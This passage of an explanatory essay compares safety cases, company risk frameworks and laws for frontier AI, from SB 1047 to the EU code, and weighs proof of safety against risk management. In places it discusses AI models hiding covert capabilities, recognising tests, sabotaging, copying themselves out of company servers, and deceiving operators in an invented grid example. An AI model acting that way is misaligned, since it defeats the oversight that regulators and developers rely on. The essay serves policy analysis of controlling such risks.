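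Safety cases work best for systems that engineers designed to a specification. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why they are harder to make for AI. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, there is often no agreed correct answer to test against, and a company that builds a product on somebody else's model may find that the model has changed. A sound safety case could therefore be out of date a month later.

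Feakins and colleagues also criticise how AI researchers have used the idea. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not merely because the engines passed a final test. Many AI safety cases focus on the moment of release and amount to a claim that testers found nothing bad enough to stop it. Feakins and colleagues want the argument to begin before training and continue until the company retires the model. This advice is sensible but harder to follow for a neural network than for an engine, because nobody can reliably predict how a choice in training will affect the finished model's behaviour.

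The argument's strength also depends on how the doubts combine. If a case rests on ten claims and its author is 99% sure of each, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require each claim to have at most a one in ten million chance of being wrong. Murray and colleagues note that calculations of overall confidence often assume the arguments are independent, which is frequently doubtful.

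*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses Assurance 2.0, a method that requires an argument for safety, the objections that could defeat it, and a statement of confidence and remaining risk. The paper adds a check on the decision-makers, because AI can now write a convincing safety case that nobody in the company understands. They would have to show that they can explain, challenge and revise the case, reason with it and make predictions from it, and they would list what they don't understand.

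Barrett and colleagues applied their method to a fictional robotics company and to the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that superintelligence would cause human extinction. For the book's argument, the evidence may consist of theoretical arguments instead of measurements. The researchers haven't yet tried the tests on real decision-makers.

### How companies' frameworks score

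A company's safety framework is the published policy that sets out its thresholds, safeguards and procedures, and some laws now require one. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

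One criterion, especially important for any bound on catastrophe, is whether a company states its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a combination of severity and probability. For example, a company could set a limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing more than 1,000 deaths. No company did this. Meta received a partial score of 10% for expressing a hope that research would improve the measurement of risks. OpenAI and Magic received the same score for defining severe harm in somewhat numerical terms. OpenAI defined it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't state in its framework what probability of such harm it would accept.

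Scores for loss of control were also poor, with a median of 6% for measures that would provide positive evidence that a model won't escape control. Google DeepMind's framework explicitly set no criteria for acceptable misalignment risk and called its thresholds for that risk exploratory. Hardly any company had a process for finding unidentified kinds of risk, even though such risks caused much of the trouble for reactors and the Shuttle.

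Stelling and colleagues scored documents rather than what companies do, and a company could score well with badly chosen thresholds. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, one of the rated companies, and it advocates the quantitative methods that score well under the criteria. Still, it is easy to check that none of the frameworks stated an acceptable probability.

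Parts of the method don't exist yet, so companies aren't wholly to blame. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) covers five stages of the process, from planning to mitigation, and sorts the unsolved problems into three types without proposing solutions. Some reflect a lack of scientific agreement, some a conflict between AI practice and established risk management, and others a failure to apply what experts already agree on. Only the last type is simply a matter of companies doing better. For example, risk management normally begins by describing a product's intended use, but people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and methods for anticipating misuse remain immature.

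### When the worst outcome is the loss of everyone

Risk assessments usually score a hazard by combining its probability with its severity. Feakins and colleagues observe that this method fails if there is even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, because the harm is so great that its severity appears infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity, so a 10% risk and a one-in-a-billion risk would get the same score, and a safeguard that reduced the first to the second would appear useless.

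Their remedy is to assess the particular system rigorously and apply the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle. The company asks what else could reduce the risk, rather than asking for a total score, and may deploy the system once the effort of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This focuses attention on measures people can take.

But ALARP doesn't fully avoid the problem, because it also compares costs with benefits. If the severity really were infinite, even the smallest reduction in risk would be worth any price, and the company could never stop adding safety measures, so ALARP needs a finite severity. If only the 8 billion people alive today are counted, a measure that cut the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. With the figures from the valve example, a company would have to adopt it unless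 it cost more than £160 billion. ALARP would then require almost every measure that has a real effect, possibly including long delays. Counting future generations would make it even stricter.

ALARP on its own also sets no upper limit on risk. If the best available safeguards leave a 5% risk of extinction, a company that uses them all has done everything practicable, but the risk is still far too high. British regulators consider some risks intolerable however much it would cost to reduce them. A similar ceiling for AI would require a trustworthy estimate of the risk, which brings back the problem of measuring it. Feakins and colleagues say that regulators and users should help decide how much risk is tolerable. That seems essential, because the company's decision puts everyone else in danger too.

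### A company's own conclusion

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a detailed assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own models. Its argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, rests on eight claims. One is that the models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that undetected severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". According to the report, other safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment did exist. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

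The system card of 1 September describes the danger of a catastrophe from misalignment as now "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The company raised its estimate in response to incidents short of a catastrophe, which is how precursors should be used. Its earlier reports on the narrower risk of sabotage by its models used more confident wording. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called that risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and in February 2026 Anthropic called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible".

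Words like these are hard to compare with a numerical limit. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60%. The probability of undetected misalignment that the safeguards fail to stop is then 1% × 40%, or 0.4%. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 5% gets 2%. A regulator with a limit of 1% would approve the model on the first reading and reject it on the second. But NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000 was precise and still wrong by a factor of more than a thousand, so Anthropic's wording may fairly reflect how little anyone knows.

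Outside reviewers can at least check the reasoning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), under which the company issues its risk reports, includes rules for external review. The nonprofit evaluator METR examined one section of the February 2026 report, which argued that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found significant problems with the analysis and concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim, which may still have been true.

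## Rules that demand proof of safety compared with rules that manage risk

A company that writes its own safety framework decides how much risk is acceptable, but governments can limit that choice. A proof requirement bars a developer from building or releasing a system until someone has demonstrated its safety to a stated standard. A risk-management rule lets the developer proceed as long as it looks for dangers, reduces them and reports what it finds. Many laws and proposals fall between the two.

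### A numerical limit and a conditional ban

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed one of the strictest standards. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) quotes his argument that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, an acceptable chance of extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

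The gap may be larger. The same article reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and that Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, put it at 25%. Those figures are 10 million to 250 million times Russell's limits. They aren't yearly figures, though, and Russell's ratio would fit a yearly risk of up to 1%.

Nobody could show that a system meets such a limit by observing it. Under the 3/n rule, a limit of one in 100 million per year would require 300 million years without a catastrophe. The nuclear industry didn't demonstrate its safety by observation either. Reactors worldwide have had about one core-melt accident per 5,000 reactor-years, a rate 2,000 times Russell's figure for meltdowns, although that record includes some old designs. Nuclear regulators rely on calculations from a model of the reactor, and nobody has a comparable model for extinction.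 If no method can show that a system meets a limit, the limit is in effect a ban, even if the system is safe.

The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, openly calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. A commenter on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quoted a poll in which 64% of people thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

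The statement doesn't require a mathematical proof. A proof might help to produce a consensus, but so might years of successful experiments. The statement doesn't specify which scientists' views matter, how many have to agree or who determines whether they do. Ziosi and colleagues see a notable lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI, which they attribute to the speed of change. A ban would slow the change and give scientists time to catch up, but it would also leave them with fewer advanced systems to study.

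In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe what such a ban might involve. They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It would also restrict research into better training methods, because these could make a small run as dangerous as a large one. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation as the 10²⁴ limit would allow. People could keep using existing models, but the halt might last for decades.

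Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. They accept that the agreement would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, end the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They think all of this is better than a 10% chance of extinction, and point out that other industries take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

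### How the wording of SB 1047 changed

In 2024 California nearly enacted a fairly strict rule, SB 1047. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, it would have applied to models trained with at least $100 million of computation. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or incidents causing $500 million in damage. Legislators weakened its central standard twice.

An early draft of California's SB 1047 exempted developers that could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that their model had a hazardous capability. The California Legislature changed this requirement to "reasonable assurance" that the model had none. In July, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), the bill still required developers to adopt a safety protocol that gave reasonable assurance that they wouldn't produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Reasonable assurance"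 then became "reasonable care", as the bill's supporters record in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

The last change matters because assurance requires a developer to have grounds for believing that its model is safe, while care concerns the developer's conduct. A driver can take reasonable care and still hit a pedestrian. Likewise, a developer could take every precaution a careful company would and still not know whether its model was safe. If no method can establish a model's safety, a strict reading of "assurance" stops the project, while "care" lets it continue with the best precautions available.

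The version of *SB 1047* that the California Legislature passed required a developer to protect its model against theft and misuse before training it, be able to shut it down completely, and write a protocol that satisfied the duty of care, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). Mowshowitz's conclusion that nobody would ever have had to "prove" anything is right about the duty of care, but the bill also prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm. A developer would therefore have needed some idea of how large the risk was, and the bill gave no number for "unreasonable".

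Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, and asked whether regulators should look at a system's actual risks instead. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes him as agreeing that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His objections were more about which models the law covered and the evidence behind it than about how much a developer had to show.

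### What two AI companies proposed in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed rules that would hold back AI systems that lack sufficient safeguards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. Amodei writes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", so he isn't asking for absolute proof of safety. He also rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

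The testing element comes closest to a proof requirement. In Parekh's summary (2026, in *AI*), government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers including loss of control, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. A qualified agency would also hold back models that had reached a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh compares this to a licence to train. The effect would depend on what happens if the tests are inconclusive, because an agency that has to find a danger before it can act is much weaker than one that can withhold approval until it sees evidence of safety.

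The proposal on self-improvement doesn't require companies to demonstrate safety. Amodei recommends that they wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, though it has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety work.

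Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Amodei's proposal hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He supposes that dangerous self-improvement might take six more generations of models. A 14-day wait per generation would then add 84 days in total, and even a 90-day wait would add less than a year and a half. A wait is useful only if people can find and fix problems during it. Others think Amodei wants too much regulation, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

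In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human abilities, and pass each limit only after showing that they have enough safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

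They would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Perplexity is easy to compute, but it measures ability and not danger. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their goals and in the tools they control.

### Laws in force or about to take effect

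The safety chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign the code must state in advance which risks they would accept, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must assess the risk of losing control of a model, among others. The code is stricter than a duty to publish, because a company that can't justify accepting a risk has to stop. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and these don't have to include a probability of catastrophe.

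California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, mainly requires disclosure and does not require government approval before a model is released. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 had, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish frameworks and disclose critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large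 frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

| Rule or proposal | What a developer has to show or do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's limit | Extinction risk below 1 in 100 million, or lower | Proposal |
| Superintelligence Statement | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Open letter |
| SB 1047, July 2024 | Reasonable assurance of no unreasonable risk | Amended in August 2024 |
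| SB 1047, as passed | Reasonable care, and no release with an unreasonable risk | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Amodei's plan | Safeguards that match the model's abilities, with outside tests | Proposal |
| OpenAI's plan | Enough safeguards to pass each capability limit | Proposal |
| EU code of practice | Risks acceptable under the developer's own criteria | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding |
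| SB 53 | Published framework and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Published framework and incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Independent audits as well, from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

None of the laws in the last four rows requires a formal guarantee or sets a maximum probability of existential catastrophe. The state laws may also face federal pressure. Parekh writes that President Trump signed an order to curtail state AI laws, though states have continued to pass them. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed.

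### When the evidence is inconclusive

The burden of proof affects a decision only when the evidence doesn't settle whether a model is safe. Suppose developers want to release 100 models, of which two are dangerous. Tests show that 60 of the safe models are safe and that one of the dangerous models is dangerous, but are inconclusive for the other 38 safe models and the other dangerous one. The regulator blocks all 39 of these if developers have to demonstrate safety, and permits all 39 if the regulator has to demonstrate danger.

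The better rule depends on how much harm the one dangerous model could do. If it could cause $1 billion in damage and each safe model would bring $100 million in benefits, blocking all 39 prevents $1 billion in losses but gives up $3.8 billion in benefits. If it could end civilisation, preventing that would matter far more than the benefits of the 38 safe models. This is a good reason to shift the burden of proof as the possible harm grows, as Amodei's capability thresholds would do. Better tests would help under either rule, because fewer decisions would depend on who bears the burden of proof.

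If no test can show that a model is safe, a rule that requires proof of safety blocks every model. Supporters can reply that this is the right result and that it gives companies a strong reason to pay for research into better methods. That incentive works only if the standard looks achievable. A company might invest heavily to meet a risk limit of 1 in 1,000, but if the limit is 1 in 100 million and no known method comes close, it may decide that its money is better spent on lobbying against the law or moving abroad.

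Companies can comply with either kind of rule on paper without making their systems safer. Under a proof requirement, a developer could use a weak specification, like those of the AI-written programs that Vempaty and colleagues examined. It could prove that its system never sends a particular command and present this as proof of safety. A disclosure law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework gives the company a reason to promise less. An auditor can check that the company kept its promises, but that doesn't help much if the promises were vague.

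Strict rules also give a larger advantage to developers who don't have to follow them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think a joint American and Chinese pause without worldwide enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up. A disclosure law gives rivals much less of an advantage because it hardly slows developers down, but for the same reason it may not prevent much danger.

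### What another year of safety work is worth

A simple calculation can show when waiting makes sense, without any proof of safety. Suppose that releasing an advanced AI system now carries a 3% risk of existential catastrophe. Another year of safety work would cut this to 2.5%, and the delay would cost 0.1% of the value at stake, for example because new medicines arrive later. If a catastrophe destroys all the value, releasing the system now keeps 97% of it on average. Waiting a year keeps

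(1 − 0.025) × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 97.4%,

so waiting is better. The year of work would be worth its cost even if it cut the risk by only a fifth as much.

The same reasoning determines when to stop waiting. Going from 3% to 2.5% removes a sixth of the risk. Suppose each further year also removes a sixth of what remains. After nine years the risk is about 0.58%, and another year would remove less than 0.1 percentage points, so it would no longer be worth the delay. Getting the risk below one in 100 million would take 82 years. The table shows the share of the value that each policy keeps on average, for two different costs of delay:

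| Policy | Each year of delay costs 0.1% | Each year of delay costs 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Wait while another year is worth its cost | 98.5%, after 9 years | 99.96%, after 35 years |
| Wait until the risk is below 1 in 100 million | 92.1%, after 82 years | 99.9%, after 82 years |

Russell's limit does worse than immediate release if we assume the higher loss from delay, but almost as well as the best policy if we assume the lower one. Someone who thinks mainly of people alive today, many of whom would die during an 82-year delay, might find even the 0.1% too low, while someone who hopes civilisation will last for millions of years would see one year as a tiny part of the total. Much of the disagreement about strict limits could therefore come from different views about how much the future counts, even between people who agree about the risk.

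The table assumes that somebody can tell when the risk has fallen far enough. If nobody can, a limit of one in 100 million amounts to a permanent ban. If delay loses 0.1% a year, then after about 31 years the ban has lost more than an immediate release would have, even if the system carries no risk by then.

The example makes other assumptions that could easily fail:

- The probabilities are correct, and the extra year really does reduce the risk. In practice, both figures would be judgements.
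- Delay carries no existential risk of its own. If advanced AI would prevent pandemics or wars, waiting costs more than the example allows.
- People care only about the average outcome and give no extra weight to avoiding ruin.
- Nobody else releases a dangerous system in the meantime.

The last assumption has a large effect. Suppose a less careful rival might release its own system during the year, with a 4% risk. If the rival certainly will, waiting raises the risk from 3% to 4%. If there is a probability q that it will, the risk after waiting is

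2.5% + 1.5% × q,

and waiting is worthwhile only if q is below about 27%. The figures that justify a shared delay may therefore not justify waiting alone. This supports an agreement between developers, not a race, since all of them might prefer a world in which everybody waits.

### The case for precaution against ruin

Some people think decisions about risks of ruin shouldn't be based on averages. *The Precautionary Principle* (Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues, 2014), a paper mainly about genetically modified crops, makes the best-known version of this argument. It distinguishes harm that stays local from harm that can spread through a whole system and can't be reversed. The paper argues that ordinary risk management is suitable for local harm, but that anyone who wants to take a risk of systemic ruin should have to show with near certainty that it is safe, and that a lack of evidence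 of harm isn't enough.

Supporters of rules that demand proof argue that small risks of catastrophe add up when they are repeated. A gambler who stakes a small share of his money on favourable bets can recover from his losses. But if each bet also carries a small chance of losing everything, he will eventually go broke, however good the odds are otherwise. Similarly, an AI industry that accepted a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe with each of 1,000 releases would have about a 63% chance of causing one, and no benefit from the earlier releases could make up for it. A regulator who compares costs and benefits one release at a time could approve all 1,000 without considering their combined risk.

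The argument also applies when the size of the risk is unknown. If experts disagree about whether it is 0.4% or 10%, and nobody can test either figure, caution protects people in case the higher one is right. Unlike extinction, a mistaken delay can be reversed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers put the odds of AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. Someone who takes those odds seriously can conclude, without a formal theory of ruin, that developers should have to provide more evidence of safety before they continue.

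This argument strongly supports treating existential risk differently from ordinary accidents and giving the whole industry a shared risk budget, but it gives weaker support for requiring near certainty of safety. A rule against every possible path to ruin would forbid too much, since almost anything could contribute to a catastrophe through some unlikely chain of events. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by applying their principle only where harm could plausibly spread through the whole system. Advanced AI seems to meet that condition, but so might some ways of stopping it. An unsuccessful ban could move development into secret military projects, and a permanent one could leave people without tools against an engineered pandemic. If every option carries some risk of ruin, the principle doesn't determine which is safest, and somebody still has to compare the probabilities.

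### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would put less weight on controlling the AI systems themselves. They expect AI to transform society, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast this happens. For instance, AI might design drugs quickly, but clinical trials would still take years. They favour many kinds of defence and call resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected.

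The best argument for resilience is that highly capable models will probably remain widely available. A proof about one company's model doesn't protect anyone from a different model that someone has downloaded, but a hospital with good offline backups can recover from an AI-enabled cyberattack no matter who made the AI. Resilience also doesn't require correctly predicting which system will fail. ARIA moved its Safeguarded AI programme toward resilience for similar reasons.

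Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a major AI disaster in the next decade and a 5% chance that such a disaster would become an existential catastrophe. The overall existential risk is then 0.5%. If developers who account for half of the disaster risk accept a strict rule that makes their systems ten times safer, the overall risk falls to 0.275%. If instead better defences, which work against every developer's systems, halve the chance that a disaster becomes existential, it falls to 0.25%. Doing both lowers it to about 0.14%.

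Kapoor and colleagues also argue that many AI executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome every practical obstacle. They see a growing gap between open-ended work and tasks whose results are easy to check, at which AI has improved rapidly. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without acting as a separate species.

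If Kapoor and colleagues are right, people will have time to notice and correct problems, and a strict limit on development would sacrifice a great deal for little benefit. But resilience is most useful against disasters that start small, and much less useful against one that kills nearly everyone at once, because few people would be left to recover. It also relies on working institutions, and those institutions stop serving people in Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment. Kapoor and colleagues do want to reform institutions, and they accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, so their position is compatible with some limits on developers.

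### Combining proofs, bounds and judgement

A regulator could combine standards, demanding proofs for small components, probability bounds where good models exist, and openly stated judgements for the rest. *The Singapore Consensus* likewise combines several methods, and calls for better quantitative risk assessment partly because this would reduce the need for large safety margins.

Safety engineers already set some goals that don't require estimating probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues give the example "no single failure shall cause loss of life". A similar rule for AI could require that no single fault lets a model copy itself out of the company's computers. Engineers might be able to prove this for the software that controls access, under stated assumptions about the hardware.

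Take an invented AI system that helps to run an electricity grid. Its developer could report the yearly risk of serious harm in four parts:

| Source of harm | Basis | Yearly risk, at most |
|---|---|---|
| The access controls fail | Proof, with an allowance for hardware faults | 0.001% |
| The system causes a major blackout | Bound from a tested model of the grid | 0.01% |
| The grid model is badly wrong | Engineers' judgement from past errors | 0.1% |
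| The system deceives its operators | Judgement of a panel, which gave 0.1% to 2% | 2% |

These add up to a limit of about 2.1%, nearly all of it from the panel's judgement about deception. A proof that made the access controls ten times more reliable would hardly change the total, whereas better evidence about deception could change it a lot. The total isn't a formal guarantee, because it depends on two judgements that might be too low. If the parts weren't listed separately, a company could advertise the system as "formally verified" based on its access controls alone.

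The regulator still has to decide what to do with the panel's range. If it permits a risk of up to 1%, the system passes on the panel's lowest figure, which gives a total of about 0.2%, but fails on the highest. The regulator could also allow a restricted version that only advises human operators while researchers look for better evidence. That would limit what a deceptive system could do directly, although the operators might come to follow its advice without checking it.

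Outsiders such as insurers can help judge the risks. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and suggests doing the same for the most severe AI risks. Insurers would have reason to estimate the cost of a large cyberattack carefully, since they would lose money if they set the price too low. They would have no such incentive for human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. For the worst outcomes, the government would have to decide whose estimate to trust and explain its choice to the public.
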